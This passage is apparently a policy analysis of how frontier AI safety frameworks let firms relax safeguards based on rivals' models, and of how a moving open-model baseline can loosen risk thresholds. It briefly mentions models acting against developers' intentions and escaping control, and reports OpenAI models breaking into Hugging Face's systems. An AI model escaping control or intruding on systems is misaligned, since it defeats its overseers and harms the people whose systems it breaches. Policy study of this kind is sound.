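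In a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies' frameworks referred to competitors' models by October 2025. The frameworks from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so when describing how to assess a model's risk, while those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in passages about adjusting safeguards.

### Anthropic's clause from 2023 to 2026

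GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The 2023 policy made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly malicious developer's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with government authorities.

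The October 2024 version made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add only a small amount of risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to press the US government to regulate. The clause remained in the May 2025 version.

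Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans include keeping its protections against known kinds of chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if its rivals don't.

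For "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research, Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their protection.

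Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and its safety is in doubt. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but has not promised to.

When Anthropic knows little about its rivals, version 3.4 leaves it free to continue, because it has a duty to delay only if it has evidence about them. The 2024 clause kept its safeguards in place in that situation, because Anthropic could lower them only after concluding that a rival lacked equivalent ones.

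The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic no longer promises to withhold potentially unsafe models if someone else releases one first. For highly capable models, the change goes further, because the duty to delay can lapse before any rival has released anything. For known chemical and biological weapons, the complaint is too strong, because Anthropic plans to maintain its existing protections regardless of what rivals do.

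Version 3.4 also has rules for arguments from marginal risk. If Anthropic believes the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk, it must discuss in its risk report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

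Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons now also has a fixed baseline. The threshold concerns work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and a footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". Anthropic therefore combines a fixed baseline that includes AI with a comparison that changes over time when it decides whether to proceed.

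### The conditions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no such clause. Version 2, from April 2025, added a section called "Marginal risk" for cases in which another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then reduce the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
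- judges that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could lead to such a release, but only if the rival's safeguards are also weaker and OpenAI meets the other conditions.

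As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published its planned rewrite of the framework, so the 2025 clause is probably still in force.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, also made no comparison with competitors. In February 2025 the company wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. It deleted that sentence in September 2025 but said it might lower its recommended security if a model's capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps this provision and allows the same comparison for safeguards against misuse.

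Version 3.1 does not list rival models among the factors for judging deployment safeguards against AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. This omission makes sense because a second dangerous system of this kind adds its own chance of an accident. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping control. Adding another such model could double the probability of an escape.

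| Company and current version | What may depend on rivals | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | The duty to delay highly capable models, and the case for going ahead despite high industry-wide risk | Disclosure in a risk report; approval by the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards for High and Critical models | Confirmation, no meaningful increase in risk, public notice, and stronger protection than the rival |
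| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Misuse safeguards and security of the weights | Internal approval of the remaining risk for misuse safeguards; for security, one option is to match or exceed similar models |

No company appears to have publicly invoked one of these clauses. Anthropic wants to prepare for a situation in which one developer pauses while others press ahead without strong safeguards, but it wrote in its July 2026 policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that it hasn't used the clause. Google DeepMind makes no such promise in its passages on rival models, so its silence is weaker evidence.

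A company can also respond to competition by rewriting its framework. Firstpost reports that Anthropic removed its pause commitment, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Counting only formal uses of the clauses would miss that decision.

### Three things a company would have to verify

According to Williams and colleagues, to justify relaxing its safeguards, a company has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase total risk. The frameworks they reviewed did not explain how companies would do this.

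At the first step, a company may overestimate the rival's model. Published test results can be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different methods. Developers have trouble assessing even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards before it had determined whether the model required them. OpenAI had full access to Astra, but two weeks before it placed the model at the Critical level, it had only preliminary evidence, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

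Outsiders have less information. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two critics from advocacy and watchdog groups argued in Fortune (2026) that OpenAI seemed to have reached its Critical level already. They relied on OpenAI's published definition and accounts of the incident. A competitor would have had much the same information, and might have treated a plausible interpretation as confirmation that OpenAI had reached that level.

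At the second step, a company is more likely to underestimate a rival's safeguards than to overestimate them. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and a tester who sends a model harmful requests may see its refusals but not the monitoring behind them. Two companies can also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards, and that competitive pressure may bias them towards underrating a rival's.

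In November 2026, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. A company in that position could hardly meet OpenAI's own requirement of rigorous confirmation. Joint testing could help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already worked together on evaluations. The first two steps are also easier when the rival's model is open, because a company can download it, remove its refusals and test it.

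At the third step, a company can be right about the rival and still misjudge the effect on total risk. OpenAI would have to decide how large an increase is "meaningful", just as Anthropic's earlier clause required it to decide what counted as "small". The company would also have to work out which safeguards it could reduce, and by how much, without increasing risk too much. For misuse, the answer depends on whether attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. These conditions for substitution often don't hold.

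Errors at the three steps compound. If a company has an 80% chance of getting each step right, given that it got any earlier steps right, it has about a 51% chance of getting all three right.

### The companies' reasons

The main argument for these clauses is that safeguards on one model protect few people when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic made this argument in its 2024 clause, and OpenAI similarly says that a rival's unsafe release would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce risk. Google DeepMind goes further, saying that certain safeguards would reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". This claim is too strong for misuse safeguards, because a refusal can still stop someone who doesn't know about the rival's model or can't use it.

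Safeguards also cost money and take time. Williams and colleagues noted in 2025 that no framework openly gave competitive disadvantage as a reason for relaxing them, although it was an obvious one. Companies have since discussed this disadvantage more openly. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic combines the two arguments in version 3.4. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, meaning that everyone might be better off if all developers held back, but no developer can achieve that alone.

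This is a better argument against pausing than against keeping misuse filters. A company that pauses can lose its place at the frontier, whereas a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons affects a small share of customers. Anthropic's current policy is consistent with that difference, since it keeps those protections whatever rivals do, and only its duty to delay depends on rivals' actions. The argument also assumes that a careful company at the frontier makes its rivals safer, or at least makes good use of its position. If its presence mainly speeds up the race, staying at the frontier could make matters worse.

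### The race to the bottom

If every company may compare itself with the least careful one, that company sets the standard for the industry. Williams and colleagues warn that a single defector could lead others to weaken their safeguards quickly, especially without a regulator to intervene. They contrast the companies' clauses with GAMAB, a principle in European transport regulation whose French name means "globally at least as good". Under GAMAB, a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the standard rises as systems improve. The clauses instead allow comparison with a less protected model.

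OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to prevent such a race, since two companies bound by it could not keep undercutting each other. But it sets a low floor. If OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests and a rival's stop 30%, OpenAI could in principle go down to 31%. If the rival is an open model whose safeguards anyone can remove, almost any protection would be stronger. OpenAI would then be constrained mainly by the condition that total risk must not rise meaningfully, which is the hardest condition to verify.

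Companies have reasons not to use the clauses. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that weakening a safeguard could increase legal liability. A company that once protected people from a danger could hardly claim later that it was unforeseeable. These incentives are stronger if the company has to announce the change, as OpenAI does.

### Whether one developer's share can be small

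One critic of marginal-risk reasoning argued that because there are only three to ten frontier developers, each one's marginal risk should be a tenth to a third of the total. If the total is unacceptable, a tenth of it probably is too.

A reader replied with an example in which the share is much smaller. In it, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system capable of killing everyone, and whichever system comes first has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance of catastrophe is 89.3% with three developers and 86.4% with two, so the third adds only 2.9 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. The critic conceded that the original estimate was too simple, but noted that it works better when each developer's risk is small. Three independent risks of 1% give a combined risk of 2.97%, and the last contributes about a third of that.

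The same reasoning applies to misuse. Suppose three companies sell equally dangerous models, and a determined attacker tries all of them. Strong safeguards fail against this attacker 10% of the time and weak ones 80% of the time, and each company's safeguards fail independently of the others'.

| Companies with weak safeguards | Chance that the attacker gets help | Added by the latest company to relax |
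|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | – |
| One | 83.8% | 56.7 points |
| Two | 96.4% | 12.6 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 2.8 points |

Once all three companies have weak safeguards, each can truthfully say that restoring its own would reduce the risk by only 2.8 points, although restoring all three together would reduce it by 72.1 points. A developer's marginal risk can be small while the total is very large because the attacker needs only one model. Each developer's marginal risk would be even smaller if one jailbreak worked on every model.

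The example partly supports the companies, since the first one to relax its safeguards adds most of the risk and couldn't cite a weaker rival as justification. But the later decisions make the increase harder to reverse. If only the first company had relaxed, restoring its strong safeguards would lower the risk from 83.8% to 27.1%. After the other two have followed, the same step lowers it only from 99.2% to 96.4%. OpenAI's clause offers some protection, because a company that must stay more protective than its rival has to strengthen its safeguards when the rival does. Anthropic's 2024 clause had no such requirement.

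The reader who gave the three-developer example agreed that marginal calculations leave out the possibility of coordination. The same reader suggested that if a single project carried an enormous risk of extinction, its developers would not want to take that risk even if theirs were the only project. Each would then be willing to hold back if it trusted the others to do the same, and conditional promises like Anthropic's might be enough if companies could verify them. Such promises are less likely to work for misuse. A company may be tempted to relax its safeguards even when its rivals hold back, because it keeps the commercial benefit while most of the harm falls on outsiders.

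## How a moving baseline loosens a threshold

A threshold can loosen even if no company invokes a clause or changes its policy. When a company measures uplift from the best open model, each stronger open release raises the score at which the company's next model would count as intolerable. The effect of this baseline drift depends on how often developers release models, how far open models trail closed ones, and where the scoring scale ends. The calculations below use invented numbers, with the same 100-point scale for novices' attack plans and 25-point limit as before.

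### Small steps that add up

Suppose novices score 30 without AI. Developers then publish the weights of five models, one after another, and novices using them average 38, 46, 54, 62 and 70. Evaluators compare the first model with no AI and each later model with the open model before it.

| Open release | Score | Uplift over the moving baseline | Uplift over the fixed baseline of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
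| First | 38 | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 46 | 8 | 16 |
| Third | 54 | 8 | 24 |
| Fourth | 62 | 8 | 32 |
| Fifth | 70 | 8 | 40 |

With the moving baseline, all five models stay well under the 25-point limit. With the fixed baseline, the fourth model fails at 32 points, and by the fifth, novices score 40 points more than they would without AI. The measurements are correct and the limit is the same in both cases.

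If each release adds d points, n releases add n × d, but evaluators who use the moving baseline check only d against the limit. The limit would allow steps much larger than 8 points. Three releases that added 24, 24 and 22 points would all pass, though together they would take novices from 30 to the top of the scale.

The verdict also depends on how developers divide their progress into releases. A model that took novices straight from 30 to 62 would fail, but four releases that each added 8 points would pass and leave attackers with the same tools. This can happen unintentionally, since developers have commercial reasons to release models often.

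Raman and colleagues predicted that total risk could grow exponentially if evaluators used existing models as the baseline. That follows if the limit on each release is a ratio. Suppose attackers have a 0.5% chance of success and each release may multiply it by up to 1.5. After five releases, the chance could be 3.8%, more than seven times as high. If the limit is in percentage points, a moving baseline alone doesn't produce exponential growth, because the total can grow only in proportion to the number of releases. The number of releases would also have to grow exponentially. Raman and colleagues do mention rising investment and the increasing number of models released each year.

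### A constant gap between closed and open models

A company that keeps its models closed faces a slightly different problem. Let g be the rate at which the best closed models' scores rise, and L the time by which open models trail them. The best open model today then scores what the best closed model scored a time L ago, so the uplift of a new closed model is

U = S(best closed model) − S(best open model) ≈ g × L

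If models gain 24 points a year and the best open model lags the best closed one by four months, the uplift is 8 points. If the closed model scores 62 today and the open one 54, in a year they will score 86 and 78. The uplift will still be 8, because it depends on the rate of progress and the lag, not on the absolute scores.

At this rate of progress, a closed model reaches the 25-point limit only if it is at least twelve and a half months ahead of open models, so the threshold now in effect limits a company's lead over open developers. A shorter lag also makes new closed models look safer. If open models were two months behind instead of four, the measured uplift would fall from 8 points to 4, even though attackers would get each new capability without safeguards two months sooner.

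A moving baseline can detect a sudden jump in capability, but only until open models catch up. Suppose a new closed model scores 30 points more than the best open one and fails at launch. If someone publishes an equally capable open model four months later, the closed model no longer adds anything over the baseline, so it passes. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers test again after changing a model's training, architecture, tools or form of release. With a moving baseline, the result can change even if all of these stay the same.

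### When the scale runs out

No score can exceed 100, so the largest possible uplift over a baseline score B is 100 − B. Once B exceeds 75, no model can add 25 points. In the example, a sixth open release with a score of 78 would make the threshold impossible to cross. If open models start at 54 and improve by 24 points a year, they pass 75 in ten and a half months.

Other kinds of limit become unreachable at different baselines. On a percentage scale, a ratio limit of R can be reached only if the baseline is no higher than 100/R. The ratio of 2.8 that Anthropic used for its planning trial would be out of reach once the baseline exceeded about 36%. The halfway test from Raman and colleagues still works at higher baselines, because it requires a gain of only 10 points when experts and novices score close together. No model can fail it once the baseline exceeds 90%.

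A company would then find no intolerable uplift just when novices could write good attack plans with a free model. Evaluators could switch to a harder task, on which people with the best open model still score low. They could then measure uplift again, but would no longer be testing for the danger that led them to choose the original task.

### Why the baseline rarely falls

Open-weight models have "no undo button" (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025), so the baseline they set rarely falls. Removing a model from the main hosting platforms can lower the baseline for casual malicious users. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, considers removal a significant barrier for them. But skilled attackers may already have a copy or know where to find one, so for them the open-model baseline can rise but not fall.

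A single careless release can reset the baseline for everyone. Suppose the best open model scores 54, and a developer with no threshold publishes one that scores 84. The new model adds 30 points and would have failed a 25-point test. A second company then finishes a model that scores 88. It adds only 4 points, so it passes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) notes that irresponsible developers could shift the baseline for all the others.

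Some leading open developers may not have set a threshold. Williams and colleagues found thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, four Chinese companies that publish some of the strongest open models, were not among them, although Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai. Government checks can also leave out open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a voluntary White House framework reviewed certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly did not yet cover open-source ones.

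A company can also raise the baseline for itself. Suppose other developers' best open model stays at 54 while one company publishes models that score 62, 70, 78 and 86. Compared with the other developers' model, they add 8, 16, 24 and 32 points, and the fourth fails. If the baseline can include the company's own earlier releases, each model adds only 8 points and all four pass. Raman and colleagues reject this comparison for open-weight models. Microsoft's wording does not exclude the company's own open models from the baseline. The small open models in its Phi series are unlikely to set the baseline, but the same wording would apply to a stronger one.

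OpenAI and the Berkeley researchers drew opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody can recall open weights. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI emphasized the comparison with existing technology more for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it could do little after publishing the weights. This comparison makes sense for a single irreversible decision because it focuses on what the release would permanently change. Over a series of releases, though, each change becomes part of the next baseline, which is why Raman and colleagues object. OpenAI's additional check against its own fixed High threshold partly answers their objection.

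### How far open models trail closed ones

The size of the lag depends on what researchers test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 index points, with a 90% confidence interval from 7 to 11. Index points don't measure uplift, so this figure is unrelated to the 8 points in the invented example.

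To estimate the lag, Epoch AI took the best open model available on each day and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. This method favors open models because it counts them as caught up when the remaining difference could be due to chance. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the leading model's, the lag grew to six months.

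The generous definition can make g × L understate the gap. Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. At that pace, closed models gain only about 4 points in four months, so a company that multiplied the pace by the published four-month lag would get about half the gap that Epoch AI measured.

The true gap may be even larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public tests. The index also leaves out unreleased closed models.

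For misuse, cyber tests are more relevant than a general index. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities. It tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. On narrow cyber tasks, the model performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November, a lag of seven months. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a lag of six to ten months.

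In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, gave a newer figure of six to seven months for the cyber lag, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

| Source and date | What the tests covered | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months, or 6 with the stricter definition |
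| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk, while Epoch AI's second estimate of the general lag was slightly longer than its first. The two organisations also use different tests. The older figures were much less precise. According to Özcan and colleagues, a 2024 report by Epoch AI put the lag at anywhere from 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

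A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI says that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. A company that used the open-model baseline for cyber in mid-2026 might therefore have measured considerable uplift, which would shrink as open models caught up.

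The lag also gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can get a similar capability without anyone monitoring them. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time, and notes that open models are much cheaper to run. A shorter lag makes defenders' job harder, yet a company that uses the open-model baseline finds less uplift from its new closed models.

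### Biological capability

The lag estimates cover general ability, cyber tasks and furniture assembly, and none measures how much an open model helps with a biological weapon. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) lists both biological and cyber capabilities among the dangers when users remove an open model's guardrails, but it reports on AISI's cyber study.

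The gpt-oss study did test biology directly, but it dates from August 2025, and open models have improved a lot since. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and DeepSeek R1-0528, one of the open models in that study, scores 142.2. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6.

A comparison with closed models is more worrying. OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold for biology, scores 147.3. GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High as a precaution, scores 150.0. If biological capability rose in step with the index, then about eight months after GPT-5's release an open model, Kimi K2.6, would have reached the level at which OpenAI applied its precautions. The uncertainty ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 overlap almost completely, so the index doesn't establish which is more capable.

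It is also unclear whether biological capability rises in step with the index. A single average can hide a weakness in one field, and a developer could leave hazardous biology out of a model's training data without much effect on its general score. A model may also be stronger in biology than its score suggests, since users can train an open model further on a narrow subject. And a general index, like other tests of a model on its own, does not measure what novices can do with the model.

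A high index score is therefore a reason to test an open model for dangerous biological help, but it can't replace the test. Anyone who uses a general index to choose the baseline could pick the wrong open model. If the index overstates that model's ability in biology, the new model will appear to add less than it does.

### Warnings about cumulative risk

Several groups have warned that small increases in risk can add up. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga describe a situation where each model may look "incrementally safe" while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this problem "risk creep", where several models might each add too little risk to cross a threshold but together create a significant risk. The Forum's warning is somewhat more credible because its members include companies that use such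 comparisons.

Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" effect, in which several companies each weaken their safeguards a little and nobody notices the combined effect. This differs from risk creep, where new models add new capabilities, but the two can reinforce each other. A stronger open model makes a closed model's safeguards look less useful, and if the closed model's developer then weakens them, attackers gain another source of help.

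One company's view of a model's benefits can also affect another company's estimate of risk. Williams and colleagues note that, under its 2025 framework, Meta considered benefits as well as risks when deciding how to release models below its Critical threshold. This could lead Meta to release a model with fewer safeguards. Other companies that compared their models with that one might then find that theirs added little risk, even if they disagreed with Meta about the benefits.

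A company that checks only its own contribution to risk has little reason to measure the total. Williams and colleagues think gradual accumulation is especially plausible without a regulator or other body that monitors that total. They add that a slow increase may provoke less public reaction than a sudden one, at least until a visible incident occurs.

Chen and Alaga, the Forum, and Williams and colleagues all warn that accumulation could happen, but they do not claim to have measured it. The arithmetic shows that a moving baseline permits accumulation, but the added harm depends on how many attackers use the models and how well defenders respond.

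### The case for letting the baseline move

Comparison with what already exists has wide support. An earlier edition of the same assessment, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge greater openness by its marginal risk relative to alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. Williams and colleagues also consider marginal risk sensible in general, and object mainly to using competitors' models as the baseline. The consensus covers how to judge the release of a model's weights, but leaves open how much risk a series of such releases may add.

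The best argument for a moving baseline is that it reflects what attackers can already get. If anyone can download a model that scores 70, withholding a closed model that scores 72 denies attackers at most 2 points, while legitimate users lose all of its other improvements. With a fixed baseline of 30, its developer would have to treat the closed model as adding 42 points.

The Frontier Model Forum weighs the consistency of a static standard against the disadvantage it could create for careful developers. It adds that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A marginal comparison can respond to all these changes, but it also allows risk creep. The Forum does not choose between the two approaches.

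Defences also change, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that an assessment of marginal risk should anticipate new ones, including those that open models make possible. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Both may be right about different defenders, since a technology company can adopt a new model much faster than a hospital can.

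A moving comparison can also help developers decide which models to test most. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive evaluation, outside audits and continuous monitoring for open releases that exceed the best closed models. But open models usually trail closed ones by months, so few would qualify. An open model could be far more dangerous than anything available two years earlier and still get less scrutiny because closed models had also improved.

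The strength of this defence depends on why the baseline rose. If novices do better because scientists have published clearer laboratory guides, a developer is right to say that its model did not cause the improvement. The argument is weaker if the baseline rose because developers approved a series of releases under the same rule. Each company can still truthfully say that its own release added little, but together the companies raised the baseline they now measure against.

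Williams and colleagues note that in biological research, people sometimes reason that one more laboratory working with a virus adds little risk when several already do. Regulators oversee those laboratories strictly and can respond if the total risk becomes too high, but AI developers do not face comparable oversight.

### Whether drift has already loosened a threshold

The rise in the baseline is well documented. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's open Qwen3 model from July 2025 scores 145.8, about 6 points below Kimi K2.6. Open models are also gaining abilities that matter for misuse. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and each attack required only one click from the victim. A new closed model that could do only the same, at the same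 price, would show no uplift over the open-model baseline.

No public case appears to show a company clearing a model because open models had improved, when it would have judged that model intolerable against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's release of gpt-oss does not qualify, because the company had separately judged the model to be below its High threshold.

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.7 comes closer to baseline drift, because the company read its threshold for novel weapons more narrowly, partly because of what existing models can do. But it is not strictly an example, since Anthropic did not reach that reading by subtracting another model's score.

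The lack of documented harm from baseline drift is weak evidence that none has occurred, because outsiders would have trouble spotting it. They would need scores for the new model, the open baseline and a fixed baseline on the same task. Companies rarely publish all three, and some, like Amazon after its large uplift study, publish no group scores.

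## Ways to fix, pair or reset baselines

Baseline drift would be easier to spot if companies said what they compared their models with. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga recommend that developers:

1. state whether they use a pre-AI or a post-AI baseline;
2. be more transparent about the factors that affect risk;
3. prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

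Stating the baseline takes almost no effort and makes a low uplift figure harder to misread. It doesn't stop drift, because a company can openly use the best open model as its baseline and still approve a long series of small increases. Outsiders would learn more from disclosure of risk factors, because two models that each add 8 points can differ in how many people use them, how closely the developer monitors them, and whether anyone can download the weights. This disclosure is riskier, since details about safeguards can help attackers get around them.

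Only the third recommendation would lower the total. It requires someone to decide what level is unacceptable and to act before models reach it, because nobody can recall open weights once they are released. For example, governments could use the time to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would reduce the risk from every model.

Other works offer few detailed remedies. Williams and colleagues left solutions to later briefs in their series. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* deliberately proposes none. It asks how to measure risk so that measurements stay comparable and capture how risk accumulates across the industry, and it classes this problem as a shortcoming in implementation, not a lack of consensus. That seems optimistic, since the companies in the Frontier Model Forum have not agreed on a baseline.

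### Reporting both comparisons

A company could measure uplift against both a fixed baseline and the best model now available, and publish both figures. Nobody appears to have proposed this as a complete rule. Raman and colleagues come close, because they see value in comparing a model with other language models as long as that isn't the only comparison. The second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in January 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also emphasises marginal risk, so a developer that follows it should have at least one of the two figures.

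In the invented example, the company would report an uplift of 32 points over no AI and 8 points over the best open model. The first figure puts novices with this model past the 25-point danger line, but because the second is small, withholding this model alone may change little.

If both comparisons have the same limit, no model can exceed it only on the comparison with open models, because that baseline is at least as high as the fixed one. Three outcomes remain:

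| New model | Best open model | Uplift over no AI (30) | Uplift over best open model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 20 | 5 | Novices stay below the danger line with either model |
| 62 | 54 | 32 | 8 | The new model is past the line, but withholding it denies attackers at most 8 points |
| 62 | 35 | 32 | 27 | The new model is past the line, and withholding it would keep attackers far below |

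The uplift over no AI should determine whether a model needs safeguards. Governments can also use it to decide whether to strengthen defences or regulate the whole industry. The uplift over the best open model is more useful for deciding whether one company should delay a launch, or how much it should spend to protect the weights from theft.

A company might still publicise the 8 points and play down the 32. *Marginal risk is BS* objects to making marginal risk an institutional concept, arguing that it justifies unacceptable risk-taking. A paired report would be open to that objection if regulators accepted the smaller figure as a pass. They could prevent this by deciding in advance that a low uplift over open models never removes the need for safeguards that the fixed comparison requires.

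The current baseline should also include only models that people can already use. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies counted the models they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

The comparison with open models needs far more participants. If the scores were success rates, about 35 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 30% and 62%, but detecting the difference between 54% and 62% would take nearly 600 per group. With only 35, the 95% confidence interval for that 8-point difference would run from about −15 to 31 points. The company could truthfully report no significant uplift over open models when the true uplift might exceed 25 points, so it should publish both the estimate and the interval.

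### Limits on the total

Regulators or an industry body could instead cap the cumulative uplift from all available models since a set date. No one seems to have proposed this, but it would directly address the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

When models are assessed one at a time, a cumulative cap gives the same result as a fixed baseline with the same limit. The two differ when attackers combine models. Suppose novices score 30 without AI, 50 with either of two models, and 58 with both. Each model alone adds 20 points, so both stay within a 25-point limit under a fixed baseline. Together they add 28 points, which exceeds a cumulative cap of 25.

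An independent evaluator would have to test public models regularly, alone and in combination. No single company would be responsible for a breach like this one. The cap would also need a rule for what happens after a breach, since an open model that exceeds the cap stays available. The rule could forbid any release that raises the total further while governments work on defences.

A limit on total risk covers what attackers can do, how often they are likely to try, and how much harm would follow. Other industries already have such limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites a US aviation standard that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should occur with a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

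Luca Righetti tried to estimate total risk for biological attacks in a December 2025 study, summarised in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). He considered AI systems that raise the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and help them plan an attack. He concluded that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six subject-matter experts and five expert forecasters arrived at similar medians, but all the forecasters were highly uncertain.

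Those 10 points are well below Raman and colleagues' 25-point limit, yet the estimated risk rises more than sixfold. The comparison is loose because the estimate also assumes help with planning, but it shows that a seemingly strict uplift limit may permit a large increase in expected harm.

A limit on total risk makes the choice of baseline less important, because the total is the same whichever baseline is used. But someone still has to divide responsibility for it. Suppose a government capped the annual probability of such an epidemic at 0.5%. Without AI the risk is already 0.15%, which leaves 0.35 percentage points for all developers combined, and the systems in Righetti's scenario would add 0.85 points. If three companies sold equally capable models, regulators would have to decide whether to attribute all 0.85 points to each company or a third to each. Nuclear regulators rarely face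 this problem because a plant has an identifiable operator.

### Resets that need a reason

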